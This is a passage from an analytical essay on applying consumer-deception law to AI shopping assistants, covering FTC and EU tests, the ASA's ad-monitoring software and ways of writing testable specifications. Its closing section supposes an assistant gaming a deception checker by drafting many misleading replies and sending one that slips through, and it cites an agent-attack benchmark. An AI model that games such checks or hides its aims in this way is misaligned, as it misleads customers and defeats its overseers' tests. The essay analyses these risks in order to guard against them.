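The American disagreement in the third row comes from a single step. The FTC and ICLE both use the three-part test of 1983 and accept that an implied claim can deceive, but they differ about whether selling a chatbot as helpful and accurate implies that it has no hidden aims. If it does, most of the FTC's conclusion follows for the paid tent comparison. If it doesn't, the rest of the test has no representation to apply to. The definition of deception can't resolve this, because the answer depends on what users understand, which somebody could measure.

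The difference between the FTC's draft and the Italian case reflects the agencies' priorities as well as the wording of their laws. The FTC focused on a promise about aims, which excludes honest mistakes, while the Italian authority asked what information users needed. Either could have chosen differently under its own law. The FTC's rule on omissions could cover a missing warning about hallucinations, and the UCPD could cover undisclosed steering. The president had set the FTC's subject in advance.

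A specification therefore needs separate requirements for mistakes and hidden aims. For mistakes, it could require the assistant to mention uncertainty in the answer itself when an error would matter, for example by saying "I couldn't find the returns policy, so please check before you post the jacket". For hidden aims, Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies document the objectives that compete with accuracy and disclose when their systems put those objectives first. A developer could turn this into a list of permitted aims and forbid the assistant to pursue any others. If the list for a shop's assistant includes "prefer our own brand when two products are equally suitable", customers should be able to read that next to the recommendation, and testers can check whether the products were equally suitable.

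## Software that looks for misleading claims

An authority can study one company's chatbot by hand, as Italy's did with DeepSeek, but no authority has the staff to read all the advertising from many thousands of sellers. Regulators, platforms and researchers therefore use software to search for messages that may break the rules.

### From an advertisement to an investigator

Suppose the outdoor shop runs an online advertisement showing a hiker in a downpour, with the words "Waterproof. Ready for a week in Scotland." A detector could process it in six steps:

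| Step | For the jacket advertisement | Legal judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Save the picture and the text | Very little |
| Extract the claim | "Waterproof" | Very little |
| Infer the implied claim | The jacket will keep its wearer dry all week | What a reasonable or average consumer would understand |
| Compare with evidence or a rule | The product sheet records unsealed seams | Whether the claim misleads, and whether that matters to buyers |
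| Rank | Place it above an advertisement with a wrong founding date | Which faults deserve attention first |
| Pass to a human | An investigator reads it and questions the shop | Whether to act |

People make some of these judgments before the software processes an advertisement. If a developer trains it on examples that someone has labelled "misleading", its output will tend to reflect that person's view of the law.

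Software often can't compare a claim with the evidence for it, because the seller has that evidence. It can find the word "eco-friendly" on a million web pages, but it usually can't see the tests that would justify the word. *EmeraldMind* (2025), a system for detecting greenwashing (misleading claims of environmental responsibility), looks for evidence in sources such as companies' sustainability reports and regulatory records. This is better than judging the slogan alone, but a company that exaggerates in its advertisements may also exaggerate in its reports.

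### The UK's Active Ad Monitoring system

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is the UK advertising industry's self-regulatory body. It applies codes written by its sister organisation, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP). The codes aren't legislation, but CAP updated them in 2025 to match the UK's new consumer law, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*.

The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites. AI models pick out those that concern a particular topic or may break a rule, and each week staff receive a list with explanations of the possible problems. According to ASA figures, the system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024 and nearly 60 million in 2025, when it contributed to 36 projects. The ASA states on its *Active Ad Monitoring system* page that AI cannot make the careful judgements that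 regulation requires, so its experts decide whether to act.

These volumes don't measure how well the system detects problem ads. The ASA's work led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads in 2025, but that work included resolving more than 40,000 complaints, so the figure doesn't isolate the system's effect. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* links 68 formal rulings to the system, nearly a quarter of the year's total.

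A trial on alcohol advertising, described in the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), provides better evidence. A language model assessed nearly 6,000 advertisements from early 2025 against all the alcohol rules. Its instructions contained the rules, examples from past rulings and principles that the ASA's experts use. Experts then reviewed everything the model had flagged and a sample of what it had not. They estimated that about 40% of the model's flags identified a possible breach (its precision) and that it flagged about 65% of all possible breaches (its recall).

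One of the flagged advertisements described a drink as "Gentle on the Waistline". The model's explanation was that this implied a benefit for weight control, and the experts agreed that it was a problem. The code bans such claims for alcohol whether or not they are true. This made the case easier, because the software had to infer what the phrase implied but needed no evidence about the drink.

The model did best on the more definite rules. About 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks had possible problems, almost all because they did not clearly state the drink's alcohol content. The phrase "the night of your life" was harder to judge. The model flagged it as linking alcohol to social or sexual success, and the experts found that the phrase needed further investigation.

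A rule with a numerical limit can still require judgment. People who seem to be under 25 may not play a significant role in alcohol advertisements, and similar limits apply to gambling advertisements. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) used software to flag anyone who might be under 30, which left a margin for error, and experts reviewed the results. Of the 4,841 advertisements with faces, the experts considered 1.7% clear breaches and a further 7.8% possible breaches.

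### Who decided that an advertisement was misleading

An accuracy score depends on who labelled the test data and what standard they applied. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels for advertising from 126 ASA rulings. The researchers had AI models generate pictures of each violation, then corrected the fault in some to produce similar pictures that complied. The labels have unusually good legal authority because each came from a formal investigation. But the researchers chose rules that somebody can assess by looking at the advertisement, so the test doesn't cover claims that only outside evidence could disprove.

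*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise influencers' posts as advertising. One of the researchers works for the Dutch advertising self-regulator. Experts separated hidden advertisements from ordinary posts, and the researchers removed labels such as "#ad" from the disclosed advertisements.

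*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects claims about products for health, weight loss and height growth from Chinese shopping sites. Experts in advertising law labelled the claims under six sets of rules based on Chinese law. The researchers kept only examples on which the AI models they tried disagreed, so models probably score lower on the benchmark than they would on ordinary product pages.

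| Study | What the models judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Generated pictures based on ASA rulings | Eight models had recall of 37% to 97% and F1 scores of 45% to 70% |
| Gui and colleagues | 1,143 Instagram posts | F1 scores of up to 93%, but over 10 points lower on ambiguous posts |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,833 texts | The best model named at least one correct category for 55% of texts, and human experts did so for 69% |

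An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. In Kim and colleagues' test, the model that found 97% of the violations had an F1 score of only 70%, which suggests that it also raised many false alarms. All three studies used models that are now outdated, so current systems may do better.

Giving a model more legal text doesn't reliably help. When Gui and colleagues replaced the names of the Dutch codes with their full text and explanations, one model's precision rose from 94% to 95% but its recall fell from 91% to 86%. A much older method based on counting words had an F1 score of 88% on the same task. The models' legal reasoning was also often incomplete, most commonly because it cited no rule, and such explanations are of little use to a regulator that has to defend its decision.

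How a developer organises the rules seems to matter more. Kim and colleagues broke each rule into yes-or-no questions about the picture, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and had a program combine the answers. With the same underlying model, this raised the F1 score for advertising from 57% to 75%. After Xu and colleagues merged overlapping categories, one small model's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 27% to 51%, even though its instructions had become much longer. Part of that gain is automatic, because the model no longer has to tell the merged categories apart.

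Other studies use weaker labels. *BLM-Guard* (2026) includes short video advertisements that professional moderators had checked, but its compliant examples are popular videos with few complaints. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, since the ASA's trial found problems in advertisements that nobody had complained about. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) asked models whether the evidence supports 1,975 health claims that British or EU regulators have authorised. The legal status of these claims is clear, but because all of them are authorised, a model that always answered "supported" would score 100% on them.

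Research on environmental claims has similar difficulties. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) had six language models classify climate advertisements and defined greenwashing as false or misleading statements about climate impact. The definition doesn't specify an audience or require that the statement affect a decision, so classifying an advertisement as greenwashing doesn't establish that it breaks consumer law. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the methods fragmented, and *EmeraldMind* identifies the shortage of labelled data as a major obstacle.

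### Errors on express and implied claims

Two sales pitches written by El and Zou's trained models show why implied claims are harder to check. One stated that a case was made of silicone, a detail the model had invented. The other praised its "high-quality materials". Software can catch the false silicone claim by comparing the pitch with the product description. To judge "high-quality materials", it has to determine whether shoppers would take the phrase as a factual claim or as puffery, which the product description doesn't show.

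Xu and colleagues examined the causes of 100 errors by each of several models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made 13 errors because a seller had left out or altered information. In another 79, it identified the relevant content but failed to find the rule that applied, or misinterpreted it. A smaller model made 26 errors of the first kind and 64 of the second. These counts don't measure how often models misjudge implied claims, but they suggest that a detector may correctly link "goodbye to tight trousers" to weight loss and still apply the wrong rule.

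Sellers also deliberately make misleading claims harder to detect. Xu and colleagues describe misspellings, emojis, euphemisms and cropped images that buyers understand but software may miss. A detector can therefore become less accurate over time even if no one changes it.

### Simulated consumers

To infer an implied claim, a detector must predict how consumers will read an advertisement. Surveying people about every advertisement would be too expensive, so researchers have considered asking language models instead. The abstract of *The Silicon Reasonable Person* suggests that models might predict everyday judgments of reasonableness, including what an advertisement probably means. It notes that only wealthy litigants can afford surveys, and that judges who guess what people think are accused of relying on elite intuition.

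Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat three published studies of human judgment, on negligence, consent and contracts, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. His method adapts the randomised experiment, in which participants see different versions of a story and researchers compare their answers. In a later version of the paper, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2026), he proposes the method as a cheap way to estimate how ordinary people judge reasonableness.

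How closely a model's answers must match people's depends on what the model is used for. Suppose a model reproduced the pattern of laypeople's answers to Furth-Matzkin and Sommers' story about hidden fees, but was off by more than ten percentage points on each question. That might be enough for a theory of how people think about contracts, but the model would be a poor tool for deciding whether an advertisement misleads 15% of its readers or 3%. Success with stories about negligence and consent is also weak evidence that a model can judge advertisements, where the question is often what a picture or an adjective suggests.

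A more direct test would use labels that people have already interpreted, like those in Davola's survey. If, for many such labels, a model closely predicted the share of people who took each meaning, a regulator would have good reason to use it for screening. The labels should be new to the model, because it may have seen published results during training.

Two errors are particularly likely. A model has read far more about waterproof fabrics than most shoppers have, so it may not be misled by a claim that would mislead them. It may also give the most common interpretation almost every time, and so miss the minority of shoppers who misread the advertisement. Asking it 1,000 times reduces random variation but doesn't correct either error.

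A survey can't determine how many misled shoppers are too many, and neither could a model that predicted people's answers perfectly. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, who also compare AI and human judgments of reasonableness, stress that reasonableness is a standard rather than a rule.

Tobia's experiments suggest that people's judgments already contain a view of how others ought to behave. A model that simulates consumers by imitating those judgments would reproduce some of that view. But it would be the public's view, and courts sometimes protect people from a rule that the public accepts, such as the rule that a signature excuses a hidden fee. Simulated consumers are therefore more useful for predicting what an advertisement conveys than for deciding what its readers should have done.

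### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector checks 1 million messages, of which 0.5% are misleading. It catches 90% of the misleading messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These invented numbers give the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Not misleading | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 54,250 | 945,750 | 1,000,000 |

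Only 4,500 of the 54,250 flags are right, or about 8%. The detector isn't especially bad, but it wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, and there are 199 honest messages for every misleading one.

Test scores can hide this. If half the messages in a test set were misleading, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The real proportion of misleading claims varies enormously with what people count. *Detecting Greenwashing* cites an Australian review in which 57% of 247 businesses made misleading environmental claims. After ruling against several airlines' green claims in 2023, the ASA checked about 140,000 advertisements and found five clear breaches. The ASA was counting advertisements rather than businesses, and its check followed a well-publicised crackdown.

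A detector can be useful to an investigator even if only 8% of the messages it flags are misleading. To find 100 misleading messages, she would have to read about 20,000 chosen at random, but only about 1,200 flagged ones. A false alarm takes a few minutes of her time and does not harm the seller. She can also start with the highest-ranked messages and ask sellers for the evidence that the software lacks.

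If the same detector blocked messages automatically, it would stop 11 honest messages for every misleading one. Sellers would lose customers, and some would probably replace accurate comparisons with vague praise, as Kraft warned. For half the blocked messages to be misleading, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% without the detector missing more misleading ones. Dishonest sellers would also learn immediately that their wording had failed, so they could keep changing it until it passed.

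Large platforms block advertisements automatically. Google blocked more than 8.3 billion in 2025, according to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*, and PPC Land reports that it now reviews most advertisements of one common type as soon as advertisers submit them. But its system also uses signals such as the age of an account and patterns across campaigns, which can help to identify a fraudster but reveal little about whether "waterproof" misleads people about a jacket's seams. The total also doesn't show how many of the blocked advertisements were honest.

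It is also hard to measure what a detector misses. In the example, only 500 of the 945,750 unflagged messages are misleading. If experts checked 1,000 of them at random, they would more likely than not find none, and might wrongly conclude that the detector catches everything. They would need to check tens of thousands, or focus on messages that the software had nearly flagged.

Software can also intervene before publication without blocking anything. If an advertisement for alcohol-free beer doesn't seem to state its alcohol content, the platform could ask the advertiser to add the figure or confirm that it is already there. A false alarm would then take an honest advertiser about a minute to answer.

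## Turning a test for past conduct into a check made in advance

A platform that asks a brewer for a missing alcohol figure before an advertisement runs applies a legal requirement before anyone can break it. This is easy because the requirement is simple. "Likely to mislead" is a standard rather than a simple requirement, and courts and agencies have mostly applied it to messages that sellers had already published. A developer who uses it to approve an AI assistant before release lacks much of what a court relies on.

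### What a court has and a tester lacks

A court usually judges a finished event. In the dispute over the Hungarian cable bill, the judges knew which date UPC had given Mr Szabó, what he did next and what it cost him. A tester, by contrast, has only a sample of the assistant's replies and must predict the rest, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

A court also hears both sides. Kraft could produce its survey, and POM could argue that it had only described medical research. When a checker marks an assistant's reply as misleading, nobody argues that customers would have understood it. For difficult replies, a developer can partly make up for this by having one reviewer argue that the reply is misleading and another defend it before anyone decides.

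Agencies also choose their cases. The FTC can ignore a company that misstates its founding date. A checker has to return a verdict on every reply, so the developer must write down the priorities that an agency can apply by not bringing a case.

Courts and agencies also give reasons, and the losing party can appeal. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of proposals to design AI systems around law, point out that in American administrative law the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. LabMD, for example, successfully challenged an FTC order on the ground that it prohibited no particular act. A checker that returns only "misleading, 83%" provides no reasons to challenge. A language model can write an explanation to go with the score, but according to the survey, current methods of explaining AI outputs are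 often unreliable, so the explanation may not describe what produced the score.

The tester has some advantages over a court. She can ask the assistant the same question 1,000 times, or change one sentence and see whether readers' beliefs change. She doesn't know how the customer's walk turned out, so hindsight can't affect her verdict. The developer can also fix a bad reply before any customer relies on it.

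### When it pays to decide in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between rules and standards by comparing their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. He also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply how it applies to an action they are considering.

A rule is most worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Suppose a developer spends €2,000 working out when the shop's assistant must mention unsealed seams, and a program can then check each reply for one cent. Having a trained person apply "do not mislead" instead costs €3 per reply. The rule becomes cheaper after about 670 replies, which a busy shop might reach in a day. If only one customer a year asks whether a tent would work as a stage prop, a person should read the answer instead.

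This calculation leaves out mistakes. A rule about seams may force the assistant to mention them to someone who asked only about colours, and it may miss a leaking zip. But Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A developer can write a rule with 20 exceptions and settle all of them in advance. If a rule is crude, the developer therefore has reason to consider adding exceptions before leaving the matter to a judge, although each exception takes more work to write and test.

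In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. A person facing a legal decision would receive only the command that applied to them, called a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard.

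This idea works better for an AI assistant than for a citizen, because a checker can read each draft reply and return it with an instruction such as "mention the seams" before the customer sees anything. That could make a standard nearly as easy to apply as a rule.

Prediction can reduce the costs that Kaplow describes, but somebody still has to state the goal much more precisely than "do not mislead" does. If the only goal is to minimise false beliefs about the jacket, the assistant should probably refuse to discuss it. If helping customers also counts, the developer has to decide how many misunderstandings to accept for the sake of a useful answer. A checker could avoid that decision by learning to predict past verdicts, but those verdicts conflict, as they did over POM's promotional items.

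### A specification built from the FTC's test

The parts of the FTC's 1983 test can be assembled into a specification that a tester could apply before release. An answer fails if at least one meaning satisfies all of these conditions:

- At least a set share of the relevant audience takes that meaning from the answer.
- The meaning is false.
- The meaning is material.

In symbols, with *t* for the set share:

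answer fails ⇔ for some meaning *m*: share(*m*) ≥ *t*, and *m* is false, and *m* is material

The fixed share is the developer's addition, since the FTC protects a "significant minority" without giving a number.

Suppose the developer has rewritten the reply about the jacket so that it still praises the waterproof fabric and the 4.7-star rating, but adds, "The seams aren't sealed, so take care in long spells of rain." Testers show it to 400 people who are planning walking holidays and ask what would happen to someone who wore the jacket for a wet week in Scotland. Of these, 72 (18%) say the wearer would stay dry, a belief that is false and material.

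The reply fails if the developer has set the threshold at 15% and passes if the threshold is 20%, even though the jacket, the reply and the readers are the same.

More testing would not settle which threshold to use. If 18% of 400 readers are misled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14.5% to 22%, so the true share could be below both thresholds, between them, or above both. With 2,000 readers and the same result, the interval runs from about 16.4% to 19.7%. The developer can then be fairly confident that the true share is between the two thresholds, but still has to choose one. They should choose before seeing the results, because someone who has just measured 18% and wants to launch will find reasons to prefer 20%.

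The words "for some meaning" cause a less obvious difficulty. Suppose a reply can convey five false and material meanings, and 12% of customers would take each one. The reply should pass a test with a 15% threshold. But in a panel of 100 readers, each meaning has about a one in five chance of reaching 15% by luck. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 70%. A tester who looks for more meanings will therefore fail more replies, even acceptable ones. The remedy is to retest any meaning that reaches the threshold with new readers.

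In practice, the developer may not need to defend either threshold. "Take care in long spells of rain" is vague, and could be replaced with "water gets in after about an hour of steady rain", which is more specific and just as short. If the second version misleads 6% of readers, it passes under both thresholds.

### What the developer can prove

Most parts of this specification depend on estimates or choices:

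| Part | How the developer settles it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The meanings | Reviewers and test readers list them | Whether they missed one |
| The share of readers | A survey, or a model that predicts its result | Sampling error, and whether test readers resemble customers |
| Falsity | Comparison with the product sheet | Whether the sheet is correct |
| Materiality | A list of important subjects, or a measured shift in choices | Whether the list or the size of the shift is right |
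| The threshold | A decision before testing | Whether other people would accept it |
| The verdict | A program combines the entries above | Nothing, if the program works |

Only the last row, the least interesting one, allows a proof. A developer can prove that the program always fails an answer when the conditions are met, but this doesn't make the 18% any more accurate.

Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees as an alternative to probabilistic specifications for AI systems that must comply with law. A guarantee is possible here if the developer moves part of the task from the language model to ordinary software. The software could detect when the assistant recommends a jacket from the catalogue, look up its seams in the product database and add a line such as "Seams: not sealed". If the assistant can recommend jackets only by selecting them from the catalogue, an engineer could prove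 that the line appears with every recommendation. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than finding no omissions in 3,000 tests. But it covers only the text on the screen, and customers may still skip the line or not know what a sealed seam is.

### Copying fixed rules

A developer who wants fewer estimates can copy rules from a blacklist or from detailed guidance. The FTC's policy on food advertising shows how an agency can turn a standard into a rule. If an advertiser claims that a food has "less fat than Brand X" and gives no figures, the agency applies the food regulator's minimum difference of 25% in deciding whether the claim is deceptive. A tester can check for that difference using only the two labels. If the difference is smaller, the advertiser may still comply by qualifying the comparison accurately enough to remove any misleading implication.

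The same structure would work for the shop. The assistant could call one tent "lighter" than another only if it weighed at least 10% less, and would otherwise have to give both weights. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but the customer still gets the facts when the assistant can't use the word.

AI researchers already derive tests from legal and company rules. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of more than 50 environments, including email, payment and customer management services, to test whether attackers could make AI agents do harmful things. They took more than 300 categories of risk from over 60 policies, including the EU's AI Act and a software company's acceptable use policy. Each of the 3,876 attack tasks has its own judge, which can check what happened in the simulation, such as whether an unauthorised payment went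 through. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded against even the most robust agent.

The project also illustrates Kaplow's point about the cost of rules. The platform and its tests took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in fees for using AI models.

Deception is harder to check in this way because a simulated shop has no record of a customer's false belief, whereas the simulated bank has a record of each payment. A developer would have to check something visible instead, such as whether the assistant mentioned the seams when asked about rain. That rule is sensible, but a developer can write it only after someone has discovered the problem.

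### Letting a model judge

Another option is to give a language model the general standard and a collection of decided cases, and have it judge each new reply. The model can then assess replies that no rule mentions, such as an answer about a tent pole.

Kolt and colleagues describe research on collecting past decisions to guide AI systems in new situations, much as lawyers argue from precedent. They also report a study that used lawyers' methods of interpretation and administrative agencies' methods of refining rules to reduce ambiguity in the written principles that developers use to train models. In their view, AI systems cannot yet handle the complex value judgments that good legal reasoning by analogy needs.

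For the shop's assistant, the value judgment would often be small. Suppose the case file contains the original jacket reply, and a customer asks about a tent with an unsealed groundsheet. The model has to recognize that the tent resembles the jacket if the customer will camp on wet ground. Current models could probably do this, but they would have more trouble deciding whether the customer should have known to ask.

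The consistency of this kind of judge depends on its instructions and its cases. The Dutch influencer study found that providing the full text of the rules doesn't reliably help. The developer should ask the model to answer each part of the specification separately: the meaning at issue, the share of readers who take that meaning, the fact that contradicts it, and the decision involved. A human reviewer can then reject an invented fact without repeating the whole analysis. The developer still needs to check the model's percentage against real readers, because a reviewer can't tell from a figure such as 18% whether it was guessed or measured.

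### Requiring evidence before the claim

American advertising law already requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The MLM Law Library illustrates this doctrine, called substantiation, with the FTC's 1972 decision in *Pfizer*. The duty follows from the claim's implied promise that the seller has grounds for it. In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC treats that promise as material because consumers would rely less on the claim if they knew the seller had no grounds for it.

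An advertiser can work through the duty in steps. It first identifies the claims that its advertisement makes, including implied ones. The agency accepts that firms seldom hold evidence for a claim they don't think they are making, but expects them to be aware of reasonable interpretations. The advertiser then asks how much support the advertisement itself promises. "Tests prove" requires tests. If the advertisement promises nothing in particular, the firm needs a reasonable basis, which depends on six factors:

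- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable

These factors transfer well to an AI assistant. A false answer about whether a camping stove is safe inside a tent could kill someone, so the assistant should rely on the manufacturer's safety instructions rather than a customer review. The product listing is enough for a claim about how many pockets a jacket has. If the assistant says "walkers report that it keeps them dry", a person or system must have read reports from walkers that say so.

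Substantiation changes the specification's second condition to "false or without a reasonable basis". Suppose nobody has checked whether the reviews behind the jacket's 4.7-star rating mention rain. If the condition covered only falsity, the tester couldn't fail the reply for implying that walkers stayed dry. With substantiation, the reply fails because the assistant relied on a rating without knowing what it was about. A developer therefore no longer gains an advantage by not checking.

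The FTC's 1984 statement allows it to consider evidence gathered after a claim is made when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate and how broad an order should be. If later tests show that the claim was true, a complaint is often inappropriate. But the firm still broke the law by advertising before it had adequate evidence, and it can't escape liability by creating entirely new support afterwards. A developer could adopt the same approach. If a survey after the launch finds that few customers misunderstood a reply, the developer can keep the reply but should still record that they released it without evidence.

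The agency also stopped demanding evidence from whole industries at once. Those industry-wide demands were expensive for everyone and produced little or no benefit over investigating individual firms. So the duty applies to every objective claim in advance, but the agency examines only some claims, usually later. For an assistant that makes millions of claims, the developer could require a stored source for each one and have people inspect a random sample.

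This approach has a weakness because "reasonable basis" is another standard. For nutrition and health claims, the FTC usually expects scientific evidence from qualified people using accepted procedures, and considers it alongside the rest of the research. Nobody has specified how much evidence a remark about tent pegs needs. A developer can also compile a large file of product sheets without learning how customers understand a claim. The file supports "the fabric is waterproof", but only a test with customers would reveal that seven in ten take it to mean they will stay dry for a week. A duty of process should therefore require evidence about customers' understanding as well as about the product.

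European product regulation has a related problem with evidence that goes out of date. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* how draft technical standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general requirements for high-risk systems into specifications that companies can implement. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy those requirements. A shop's assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but the same reasoning applies. If the assistant starts using customers' past conversations, or the shop replaces its product sheets, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use.

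### From company documents to legal alignment

Large AI developers publish specifications that already refer to law. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts. Kolt and colleagues criticise the original for giving little guidance on how to reconcile its conflicting values, and note that the revision tries to fix this. They also criticise OpenAI for illustrating "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios.

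An instruction to obey applicable law arguably includes the consumer tests. A shop's AI assistant that follows it should avoid replies that are likely to mislead reasonable customers. But a tester still has only the words "likely to mislead", without a threshold or a list of meanings. The instruction also doesn't settle which law applies. A customer in Munich might consult a Manchester shop's assistant that runs on servers in Ohio, and the American and European tests could produce different results for a reply that misleads 18% of readers.

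*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposes using law much more systematically to align AI with humans, drawing on legal informatics, the study of how computers can process legal information. Kolt and colleagues cite his work for the idea that law helps people trust and cooperate when they lack full information, and might do the same for AI systems.

They also discuss a proposal by O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) to impose legal duties on AI systems themselves, which may require treating them as legal actors. At present the duties fall on people and companies, so the shop, not its assistant, would be liable for a misleading reply. A developer doesn't have to wait for the law to change, because an assistant can follow a rule that legally binds only its owner.

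Kolt's survey calls the wider field "legal alignment" and divides it by what developers borrow from law: the content of legal rules, the methods lawyers use to interpret them, or legal structures such as an agent's duty of loyalty. The specification above borrows content, and the case file for a judging model borrows a method. A duty of loyalty would go further than either, because it would require the assistant to act in the customer's best interests. That could mean recommending a competitor's better jacket, so few shops would install such an assistant.

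Legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems, according to the survey. Consumer law is therefore one of the easier areas to borrow from, because its main tests for deception do not require proof of intent.

### A minimum that can change

The simplest objection is that law prohibits only the worst conduct, so an assistant that merely obeys it might still be unpleasant or useless. Kolt's survey accepts much of this and calls legal alignment a "lower bound" that other approaches should supplement.

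The objection is a good reason to add requirements, but the minimum still has some value, even though meeting it doesn't prove that an assistant is honest. The danger is that a company will present "passed the deception test" as that proof, or stop improving its assistant once it passes.

A more serious objection is that the law changes with politics. Kolt and colleagues treat change as mainly an advantage, because in democracies legislators and courts update the law through public processes, whereas a company can rewrite its specification in private. They credit O'Keefe and co-authors with the argument that an AI system aligned with current law would have a target that updates "automatically". They concede that engineers would have to keep the system and its tests up to date, and that law often reacts too slowly to new technology.

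The argument from legitimacy is strong for a statute that a parliament has debated, but much weaker for an agency's enforcement choices. A writing assistant that automatically followed the FTC's changing position on Rytr's review generator might have refused to generate customer reviews one month and agreed the next, even though readers were still just as easy to deceive.

A developer can deal with this by updating the specification when the law becomes stricter, since the company has to comply. When an agency relaxes its position, the specification should stay as it is until somebody decides that the old rule was wrong on its merits. Each borrowed entry should therefore carry its source, its date and the reason for adopting it. This approach would keep a useful rule about false reviews from disappearing because of an election, but it also leaves more power with the company, which supporters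 of legal alignment hoped to avoid.

### Training against the test

Sellers have always adapted to the rules, but an AI system can adapt to a fixed test far more thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to "game" benchmarks of legal compliance. A system can also become fitted to a benchmark without anybody intending it.

Suppose a checker catches 90% of misleading replies. To increase sales, the assistant drafts ten persuasive replies to each question and sends one that passes. If all ten are misleading and the checker's errors are independent, at least one will pass about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single misleading reply. Training has a similar effect over a longer period, because it rewards wording the checker tends to miss.

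The threshold also becomes a target. If the limit is 15% and slightly misleading replies sell more jackets, training will push replies towards 14%. Each reply passes, but customers are worse off than they would be with an assistant not optimised for sales.

In consumer law, the general clause behind the blacklist gives some protection against this. A developer can get similar protection by keeping part of the test out of training. Each month, new readers could judge a random sample of real replies, and their verdicts would never affect the assistant's rewards. Kolt and colleagues similarly recommend expert review to find problems that automated benchmarks miss.

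If the checker's estimate of misleading replies stays at 2% while the readers' figure rises from 3% to 9%, the assistant is probably exploiting the checker's mistakes. The developer should then repair the checker and reduce the pressure to sell. If the developer also adds the readers' verdicts to the training data, it will need a new group of readers to find out whether that worked.
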